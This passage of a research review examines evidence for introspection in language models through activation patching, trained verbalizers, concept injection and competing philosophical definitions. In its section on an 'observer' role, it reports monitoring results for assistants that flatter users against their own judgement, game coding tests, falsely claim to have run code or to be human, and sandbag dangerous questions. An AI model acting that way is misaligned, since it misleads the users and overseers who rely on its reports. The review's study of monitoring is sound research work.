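The target beats the larger Llama and Qwen, by a wide margin on whole activations. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, does just as well as the target, so the advantage doesn't depend on being the same model. Belinda Li and colleagues measured how similar each explainer's activations were to the target's on the same text. The similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the Instruct version, 21% for the 70B model and about zero for Qwen. This ranking largely matches the order in the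 last column.

The conversion matrix also matters a great deal. For the 70B scores in the table, the researchers first fitted the matrix to align the two models' activations. With a random starting matrix, the same model scored 63.9 and 12.6. Qwen's 21.1 is below the score for copying the label of the nearest training feature, so Qwen doesn't seem to have learned a usable conversion for whole activations. Its failure there is better evidence about the conversion than about any special knowledge Llama has of itself.

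The hypothesis fails as stated when Gemma-2-9B is the target. The Instruct version described the base model's features better than the base model did, scoring 57.1 compared with 43.5. The researchers think instruction training made it a better explainer, which outweighed the slight mismatch between its activations and the base model's.

A model needs fewer examples to learn to explain itself than another model needs to learn to explain it. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. This is useful in practice whatever the cause, because correct labels are hard to produce.

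### Predicting the effect of an intervention

The other two sets of questions ask what would happen if someone intervened. In activation patching, the researchers run a model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the sentence, the position, the layers and the inserted activation, and has to predict whether the answer changes and to what. In input ablation, the model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the answer would be without the hint. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to explain themselves and each other. The scores are the share of predictions that were exactly right:

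| Intervention | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing a hint | Llama | 63.8% | 56.7% |

In all four comparisons, the best explainer of the target model is the target itself, even in the two where the target is Llama and Qwen is otherwise the stronger explainer. Untrained Qwen scored 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on hints, so the training was necessary.

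A further experiment limits how much the patching result shows about reading activations. When Belinda Li and colleagues trained Qwen without giving it the inserted activation, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above the 54.1% that Llama scored on Qwen with the activation. Llama likewise scored 45.2% on itself without the activation, above the 41.7% that Qwen scored on Llama with it. Most of the self-advantage must therefore come from something other than reading the activation. A copy of Qwen probably predicts Qwen's responses to such sentences better than Llama does because it responds to them in much the same way.

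The hint task involves no inserted activation. A copy of the target can try the question itself and tends to make the same mistakes, whereas another model has to learn those mistakes from examples. The copy's advantage comes from repeating the target's behaviour, which doesn't require inspecting the state that produced the original answer.

### Mixed results on behaviour

Other comparisons of behaviour have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a similar pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained each on claims about how its own behaviour, or the other's, would change after an edit to the prompt. Models trained on claims about the other did as well as those trained on claims about themselves. The hint task may favour self-explanation more because the answer depends on which questions a model gets wrong, which another model has little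 basis for guessing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (how random their choice of words is) no better than other models'.

Two studies found that a model has an advantage over other models in reporting on itself. One of them, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), compared a model's explanation of its own answer with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. Since both models had given the same answer, the difference can't come from their explanations defending different conclusions.

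*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain as a skill learned from labels. The researchers trained a model on fixed explanations of an earlier version's behaviour. The training also changed the model's behaviour, and its explanations ended up fitting the new behaviour better than the old behaviour it was trained to describe. A separate decoder that had only memorized the labels should have kept describing the old behaviour. The result suggests the explanations draw on whatever now produces the behaviour, though the model could again do this by working out what it would do.

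### An observer that shares the assistant's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), from the AI research lab Transluce, uses self-report to catch misbehaviour. The researchers added an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant and answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The assistant never receives the questions or the answers.

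The researchers trained the observer on about 45,000 examples of two kinds. In one, the observer receives a user's prompt and predicts something about the assistant's reply, such as how it will begin. In the other, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer answers questions about the reply without seeing the instruction. They also kept training the assistant to imitate its original version so that its behaviour would change as little as possible.

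They then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour it had not trained on. These include agreeing with a user against the assistant's usual judgement, gaming the tests in a coding task and falsely claiming to have run some code. Each method gives every transcript a score for how likely the behaviour is, and AUROC is the chance that a transcript with the behaviour scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages over the five tests were:

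| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same kind of training in the assistant's own role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest, then asking it | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, another model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small with the observer's training data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super with the observer's training data | 0.647 |

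None of these questions is about an activation. To test for agreement with the user, for instance, the researchers ask whether the assistant's verdict would have been different if the user hadn't given an opinion. They find the right answer by sampling the assistant's replies to both versions of the prompt. An observer could do well by predicting the assistant's behaviour, even if it could not describe any internal state that the behaviour doesn't reveal. The paper raises this possibility and suggests injection experiments to investigate it.

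The last two rows are meant to show what sharing the assistant's weights adds. Both models are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and learned from the same examples, yet they did far worse, and GLM-5.3 beat both without that training. The gap is especially suspicious on the test where the assistant claims to have run code or to be human, because those lies are visible in the transcript. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on it and the observer 0.984, but Inkling-Small scored at most 0.627. Lack of access to the assistant's internals can't explain that score, so something probably went wrong with Inkling-Small's training or with the answer format. On a test of whether the assistant gives wrong answers to dangerous questions, Inkling-Small scored up to 0.851, above the observer's 0.814. (An appendix also puts its best average at 0.663, not 0.684.) The difference of more than 0.2 between the observer and the other models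 is therefore much weaker evidence for privileged access than it appears. It would help to know how the two models scored before the training, or how GLM-5.3 would score after it.

The observer also lacked access to the original computation in the main test. The original assistant wrote those transcripts, and the fine-tuned observer computed its own activations when it read them. The observer scored slightly lower, 0.899, on transcripts from the fine-tuned assistant, whose weights it shares exactly. If it relied heavily on the exact state behind a reply, one would expect this score to be higher. The researchers suggest the score was lower because the fine-tuned assistant had drifted away from the behaviour in the training examples.

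Fine-tuning also raised the assistant's own score from 0.776 to 0.892 when the researchers questioned it directly, even though they had trained a separate observer role. Some of the observer's skill may have spread to the assistant, or the assistant's behaviour may have become easier to judge. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison with the activation oracle is also uneven. The oracle receives activations but not the transcript, its adapter is smaller, and it had learned mainly to predict facts about users and surrounding text. To test whether the training data made the difference, the researchers trained another oracle on the observer's examples. On transcripts from the fine-tuned assistant, this oracle averaged 0.817, compared with 0.849 for the original. The examples alone therefore don't explain the observer's lead, though they may suit an observer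 better than an oracle.

The oracle did better on a different task, in which it saw only a user's prompt and had to answer a multiple-choice question about the assistant's upcoming reply. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for GLM-5.3. The questions came from the project that developed the oracle's training recipe, and a fifth of the oracle's training examples were predictions of such replies. Even so, the oracle, a verbalizer working from activations, predicted the assistant's replies better than the observer, which runs on nearly the same weights as the assistant.

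## What each method shows about access to internal states

A model, or a trained copy of it, can sometimes describe the model's activations accurately, but researchers disagree about whether this is introspection. Lindsey counts his injection experiments as evidence of introspective awareness, though he calls that awareness highly unreliable. By contrast, he thinks patched self-decoding only "tricks" a model into analysing its states.

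### What the trick consists of

SelfIE's prompt presents an activation as a user's message, and the model summarizes that message. The model doesn't need to recognize that the message is one of its own activations to do this.

Part of the trick depends only on the prompt's wording. An activation oracle's prompt gives the layer number and marks where the activations go, so they aren't presented as something else. But the oracle could still process them much as it would process unfamiliar words, so labeling the activations accurately doesn't make the method introspective.

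Tricking a model about its own plans doesn't rule out introspection. In the experiment with prefilled words, Lindsey injects the concept "bread" on the tokens before the word appears, which he says might "trick the model into believing that it planned to say the word". He still takes the result as evidence of introspection, because the model seems to check the word against a stored state.

The experimenter chooses the state in both patching and concept injection, so any objection to that choice applies equally to both. Patched activations are more natural in one respect, since they usually come from the model's processing of a real text, whereas models don't encounter injected vectors in training.

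The two methods require different things of the model. In patching, the experimenter marks a position and the model describes what is there. In an injection trial, the model has to determine whether a concept was injected, and the text is the same either way.

That difference mostly disappears once the model only has to name the concept. In one experiment, Lindsey adds a vector to the tokens of a sentence and asks the model which word it is thinking about. Karvonen and colleagues add a vector to placeholder tokens and ask their oracle a question about it. In both cases, attention blocks have to carry the content from those positions to the answer. Lindsey's model must also keep the concept separate from the sentence, which it can still copy, but both models could name the concept in the same way. Lindsey is not surprised that the model can name the concept once it has noticed an injection.

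### The four criteria, one at a time

Lindsey's criteria give different results for the two kinds of patching and the two halves of the injection task:

| | Untrained patching | Trained verbalizer | Detecting an injection | Naming the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sometimes | Often on topics, less on details | On some trials, with few false alarms in the best models | Usually lower than detection |
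| Grounding | In part | In part | Yes, but perhaps only in something being unusual | When the name is right |
| Internality | Yes, for the first words | Yes, for the first words | Yes, when the answer comes first | Doubtful when the name comes late |
| Metacognitive representation | No evidence | No evidence | Indirect evidence | Little evidence |

Accuracy favours trained patching. Pepper and colleagues' simplest adapter led to the right topic out of about 50,000 in 79.4% of cases, whereas Opus 4.1 passed the injection test on about 20% of trials. The right answers also carry very different amounts of information. Singling out one of 50,000 equally likely topics takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections, never raises a false alarm and receives an injection on half the trials. Its answer then carries

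H(0.1) − ½ H(0.2) ≈ 0.47 − 0.36 = 0.11 bits

where H(p) is the uncertainty about an answer that is "yes" with probability p. (Opus 4.1's own detection rate may be higher than 20%, since that figure requires the right name as well.)

A description is grounded only if it depends on the aspect of the state it describes. In a patched description, only the words that would change with the activation meet this requirement. The rest may come from the inspection prompt or the verbalizer's own knowledge, as the PersonaQA experiments showed. A "yes" on an injection trial depends on the vector, since the answer is "no" without it. But a "yes" means that someone injected a thought, and if other causes of an unusual state also produce that answer, it depends on something broader than the injection.

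Both methods can meet the internality criterion. A patched description doesn't start from anything the target model wrote in the original run, so its first words can't be inferred from that output. An opening "yes" in an injection trial also meets the criterion, because the model has not yet written any of its reply. A concept named 40 words into the reply meets it less clearly, because the vector has already shaped the text and the model could infer the concept from what it has written.

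Metacognitive representation is the criterion that could justify Lindsey's distinction. A prompt such as "What is the meaning of X?" gives the model no reason to represent X as its own state. An oracle may have learned that its placeholders contain something to interpret, but that content comes from another run and often from a model with different weights. The yes-or-no question gives detection an advantage on this criterion, but even here Lindsey requires very little, since he allows that the model may represent only some property of the injected thought, such as its being unusual in context.

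So his argument justifies treating detection differently from patching, but it gives much less reason to treat naming differently, especially when the prompt or the start of the reply already says there is a thought to name.

### Two conditions for a stronger claim

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel argue that even detection falls short of introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. Second-order computation means that the report comes from representations about other representations.

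They explain the second condition with sentiment analysis. A model uses its hidden states to label a film review as positive, as it does for every task, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length passes a threshold, which could detect interventions reliably without monitoring the state as a state.

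They first re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which a model received sentences with labels computed from its own activations and had to label new sentences. The sentences described actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". In one version, the labels showed where an activation fell along a direction that separated moral violations from acceptable actions. A model could succeed by working out from the examples that the labels were about morality.

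To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction. Llama's accuracy dropped to nearly what it would get by always giving the more common label. Another version used the directions along which the activations varied most. A simple classifier given only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels in that version at least as well as the model did.

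The next experiment they re-examined used Patchscopes. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that came with a false answer, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" (The right answer is Paris.) They patched the activations from each reply into the prompt "Sure, I will tell you about x" and checked whether the descriptions mentioned Paris or London. The score for an answer b, which they call its belief dominance, is

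BD(b) = (1 / nL) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i,ℓ , b)

where n is the number of tokens in the reply, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if b appears in any description of the activation h_i,ℓ and 0 otherwise. They sorted the scores into three groups, gave the model 30 labelled examples and had it predict the group for new questions. They took its success as a sign that it could introspect on its beliefs.

Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the input vectors of just two names, the subject of the question and the false answer. It never received the question or any other activation, yet it did at least as well as the models:

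| | Llama 3-70B | Input classifier | Gemma 3-27B | Input classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the right answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Score for the false answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The classifier learned from 450 questions and the models from 30, so comparing their scores isn't a fair test of ability. But the classifier's result does show that the names alone contain enough information to explain the models' scores.

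No unaltered model could meet the first condition if it were taken literally, because anyone with the model's weights and input could recompute its activations while it reads a prompt. "Recoverable from the input" therefore has to mean recoverable by something much simpler than the model, which is the sense used in these experiments. Concept injection avoids the problem because the vector doesn't come from the prompt, and Singh and colleagues accept that it meets the first condition by design.

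### Injected thoughts and planted obsessions

Their doubts about concept injection concern the second condition. They added trials to Lindsey's design in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, couldn't stop thinking about it and had to bring it up in every response. The researchers call this the "gaslight" condition. They tested 32 concepts, including sushi, democracy and Zurich.

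At first the model could only answer that it had received an injection or that nothing had happened. Gemma3-27B reported an injection on 10.9% of trials with a real one and on 48.5% of gaslight trials, but never on ordinary trials. The researchers then added prompt manipulation as a third possible answer. With one of their two wordings, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
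|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When Llama had received an injection, it was about as likely to blame the prompt as the injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They argue that success in Lindsey's design isn't sufficient evidence of introspection, but they don't claim that models lack it.

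There are two reasons to be cautious about these trials. First, when the only options are "injection" and "nothing", "injection" is a fairly reasonable answer from a model that has just been told it can't stop thinking about sushi. Second, with three options, Llama could have recognized the gaslight trials just by reading the prompt, but it answered "nothing" on 55% of them. Since it failed at a task that requires no introspection, its confusion about real injections is hard to interpret.

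The table also gives some sign that Llama could tell injections from gaslight prompts. When it reported either kind of interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a gaslight prompt. The difference may not mean much, because the rates varied a lot between concepts, but the two rates would be closer if Llama couldn't tell the conditions apart at all.

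The choice of layer may also matter. With the researchers' other wording, Llama did best with injections at layer 2, much earlier in the network than Lindsey's. A concept injected that early could lead to states similar to those from a written one. But Singh and colleagues searched layers up to 79 and report the setting with the most correct answers, so a later layer would not necessarily have helped.

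The most important reply is that Lindsey's fourth criterion doesn't require a model to know where an unusual thought came from. Singh and colleagues agree that noticing a thought and identifying its source are distinct abilities. They say a model could genuinely monitor its thoughts without representing their source, or could identify the source from a crude cue. Passing their test therefore wouldn't prove introspection, and failing it wouldn't rule it out.

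Researchers disagree about whether a signal that something is unusual is about the model's own state or is only a step in the process that makes the model answer "yes". Singh and colleagues suggest that the case for the first view would be stronger if the signal responded to other relevant kinds of abnormality, if the model also used it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence, and if the signal could be separated from the cue that triggers it. For example, a detector that represents interventions should respond to one that leaves the activation's length unchanged, and should not respond to a long activation that no one has altered.

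### Reporting where the vector is

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) answer part of the objection in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They hold that a model that detects an internally caused change has introspective access if its report is grounded, is internal and doesn't directly translate the change into words, so they don't treat anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection.

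In their task, the prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model must give that token's label or answer "none". They keep the text the same and use only the scores for the first output token. The model therefore can't infer the answer from anything it has written, and a general bias towards answering "yes" can't produce the right label.

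Qwen3-4B chose the right token on 54% of injection trials, Llama-3.1-8B on 44% and Gemma-3-12B on 66%, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures overstate performance on ordinary concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in an earlier round. The models also sometimes reported an injection when there was none. Llama correctly answered "none" on 63% of trials without an injection overall, but on only 13% when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

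Random vectors of the same length gave below-chance accuracy, so a large disturbance isn't enough to produce the gaslight result. Accuracy was also low when Zou and colleagues put the concept's word into the text instead of injecting its vector, so the models weren't just pointing to whichever token had the concept's meaning. This is some evidence that they treat an injection differently from text. However, an extra word in a list of ten tokens may not seem out of place, whereas an order to be obsessed with sushi does.

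The researchers also found that one or two attention heads in a later layer help select the position, while a group of 32 heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any position at all. When they reset the middle-layer heads to their values from a run with no injection, the model reported fewer positions, even if the later heads still supplied the position.

Producing a report therefore takes a further step beyond having the location, roughly the one Lindsey's fourth criterion requires. But the middle-layer heads might play the same role in any multiple-choice question with "none" as an option. If resetting them didn't affect answers to ordinary questions of that kind, they would more plausibly be specific to reports about the model's own state.

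### The advantage of working in one's own representational space

Singh and colleagues also discuss patching and trained verbalizers. They say that a model explains its own activations better than other models do because it already computes in that representational space, while another model first has to learn how the two spaces correspond. They attribute this advantage to the architecture and see no sign in it of a separate introspective process.

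Llama-3-8B explained the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. If a model had a special advantage in explaining its own activations, a close relative shouldn't have matched it.

One can accept the explanation and still call the access privileged, because the model gets something from its activations that an outsider can get only with extra training. But that privilege comes from having the weights, not from taking part in the conversation in which the state arose. Anyone with a copy of the weights has it too, including an auditor who runs the copy without questioning the target model. The privilege is good evidence that the model's later layers can use the information, but hardly any evidence that the model represents itself as having it.

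### Which results the rival definitions would count

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a weaker criterion for introspection than Lindsey does. They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants, then claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. They reject that report as mimicry of human authors. In another, Gemini correctly judged from its own writing that its sampling temperature was low. They accept this report as introspective because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the answer.

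Under this definition, correct detection and correct naming both count. So does the same model's accurate description of a patched activation, provided the accurate part depends on that activation. If the model replies "Yes, I detect a thought about apples" when a different concept was injected, only the detection would count. An oracle's answers are a doubtful case, because a fine-tuned copy of the model isn't really reporting on itself.

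*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accurate report causally linked to an internal state isn't necessarily introspection. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, they can correctly say whether they have a fever. A causal process links the fever to the answer, but they haven't introspected. For introspection, the paper requires a process that reveals internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less, assuming the outsider has no special knowledge of the case.

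In a test of the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and no better than chance. The report that Comșa and Shanahan accepted as minimal introspection seems to have been a guess based on the style of the text.

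Lindsey prefers this definition to Comșa and Shanahan's, but whether his results satisfy it depends on what the third party can examine. Someone who sees only the prompt and an opening "yes" has no other way to tell that an injection occurred, so the model's detection would satisfy the definition. Someone with the weights and activations could run the same prompt without the injection and subtract one set of activations from the other. This would reveal the injection every time and take about as much computation as the model's own run, so a model that notices one injection in five would have no advantage over that person. Song and colleagues mention that a third party might use probes, so they seem to allow access to the activations. But they exclude special knowledge, which may include knowing which normal run to use for comparison.

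Most patching results do worse by this standard. SelfIE was only about as accurate as a linear probe, which takes far less compute, and a model given only the source text did as well on average as a trained verbalizer. Cases such as the Taboo words, which the prompt doesn't contain, are better candidates. Even there, the information goes to the auditor, who is a third party.

The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that makes the information available for "online behavioural control", meaning regulation of what it is doing now. The system doesn't have to represent the states as mental. This helps the case for counting detection as introspection, since a signal that something is unusual might be enough, but the signal still has to represent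 the state.

Kammerer and Frankish don't count it as introspection when a scientist learns about their own mind from brain images, because with current technology the information usually can't guide behaviour as it happens. Ordinary patching looks very similar, since the description appears in a separate run and the original run can't use it. In one experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues improved a model's answers by copying an activation back into it, but the researchers, not the model, decided where to put it. If a model could call a patching tool on its own activations and act on the result during a task, that might count as introspection.

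Detection fits this definition better, since the signal affects the model's next word. Lindsey's experiment with prefilled words may fit it best, because the model uses something stored from earlier to decide whether to stand by a word and doesn't have to classify anything as an injection. But Kammerer and Frankish also assume that introspective information is available throughout the system, while the experiments so far suggest narrow circuits that serve particular questions. Stoljar objects in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection* that their definition is too general, so meeting it may not show much.

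### One vector, four possible outcomes

The two methods would tell us more if a researcher used both on the same vector. Pepper and colleagues decoded vectors made by Lindsey's procedure, but they used Llama models and Lindsey used Claude, so we can't compare their results vector by vector. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues came closer by having models predict scores that came from patched descriptions. Injecting a vector for the false answer changed those predictions, but this didn't test whether the models noticed anything.

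Suppose someone makes a vector for "snow". They patch it into a question about the meaning of a blank token and, separately, inject it into the same model at the same layer and strength. They also run both procedures with random vectors and let the model answer "nothing" in each.

If the model describes snow and also reports the injection, the vector contains information that the model can use in both tasks. The two answers may still depend on different information, since detection and naming can rely on different parts of the network. To test this, the researcher could remove the part of the vector that the description depends on and inject the rest. If the model still reports an injection, it is detecting something other than what it described.

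The model might also describe snow but say "no" after the injection. It can then use the information in one setting but doesn't report it in the other. The detection circuit may not respond to that direction, as seems to be true of silk and mirrors in Gemma3-27B. Or an earlier layer may favour "yes" before later ones suppress it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* describes trials where this suppression happens, so the researcher should check the intermediate layers before concluding that the model noticed nothing. Patching is most valuable to an auditor when the two tests disagree in this way, because an auditor who only asked the model would have missed the concept.

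A third possibility is that the model notices the injection but says "apple". If patching gives "snow", the model has misnamed the concept, which would be good evidence that detection doesn't depend on reading the content. If patching also gives "apple", the vector may be bad, and the model's answer may describe it better than the researcher's label does. This check would be especially useful for Lindsey's reversed vectors, which have no known meaning. He suspects that the model made up answers such as "Pennsylvania". If a separate decoding of the same vector also produced "Pennsylvania", that would count against his suspicion.

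The last possible result, that the model neither describes snow nor notices the injection, is the hardest to interpret. The vector may contain nothing about snow, or the strength or layer may be wrong. The inspection prompt may also be poor, which the large gains from Pepper and colleagues' adapter suggest is common. The researcher could inject the vector during an unrelated conversation. If the model started talking about snow, that would show that the vector carries the concept and that the problem is getting the model to report it.
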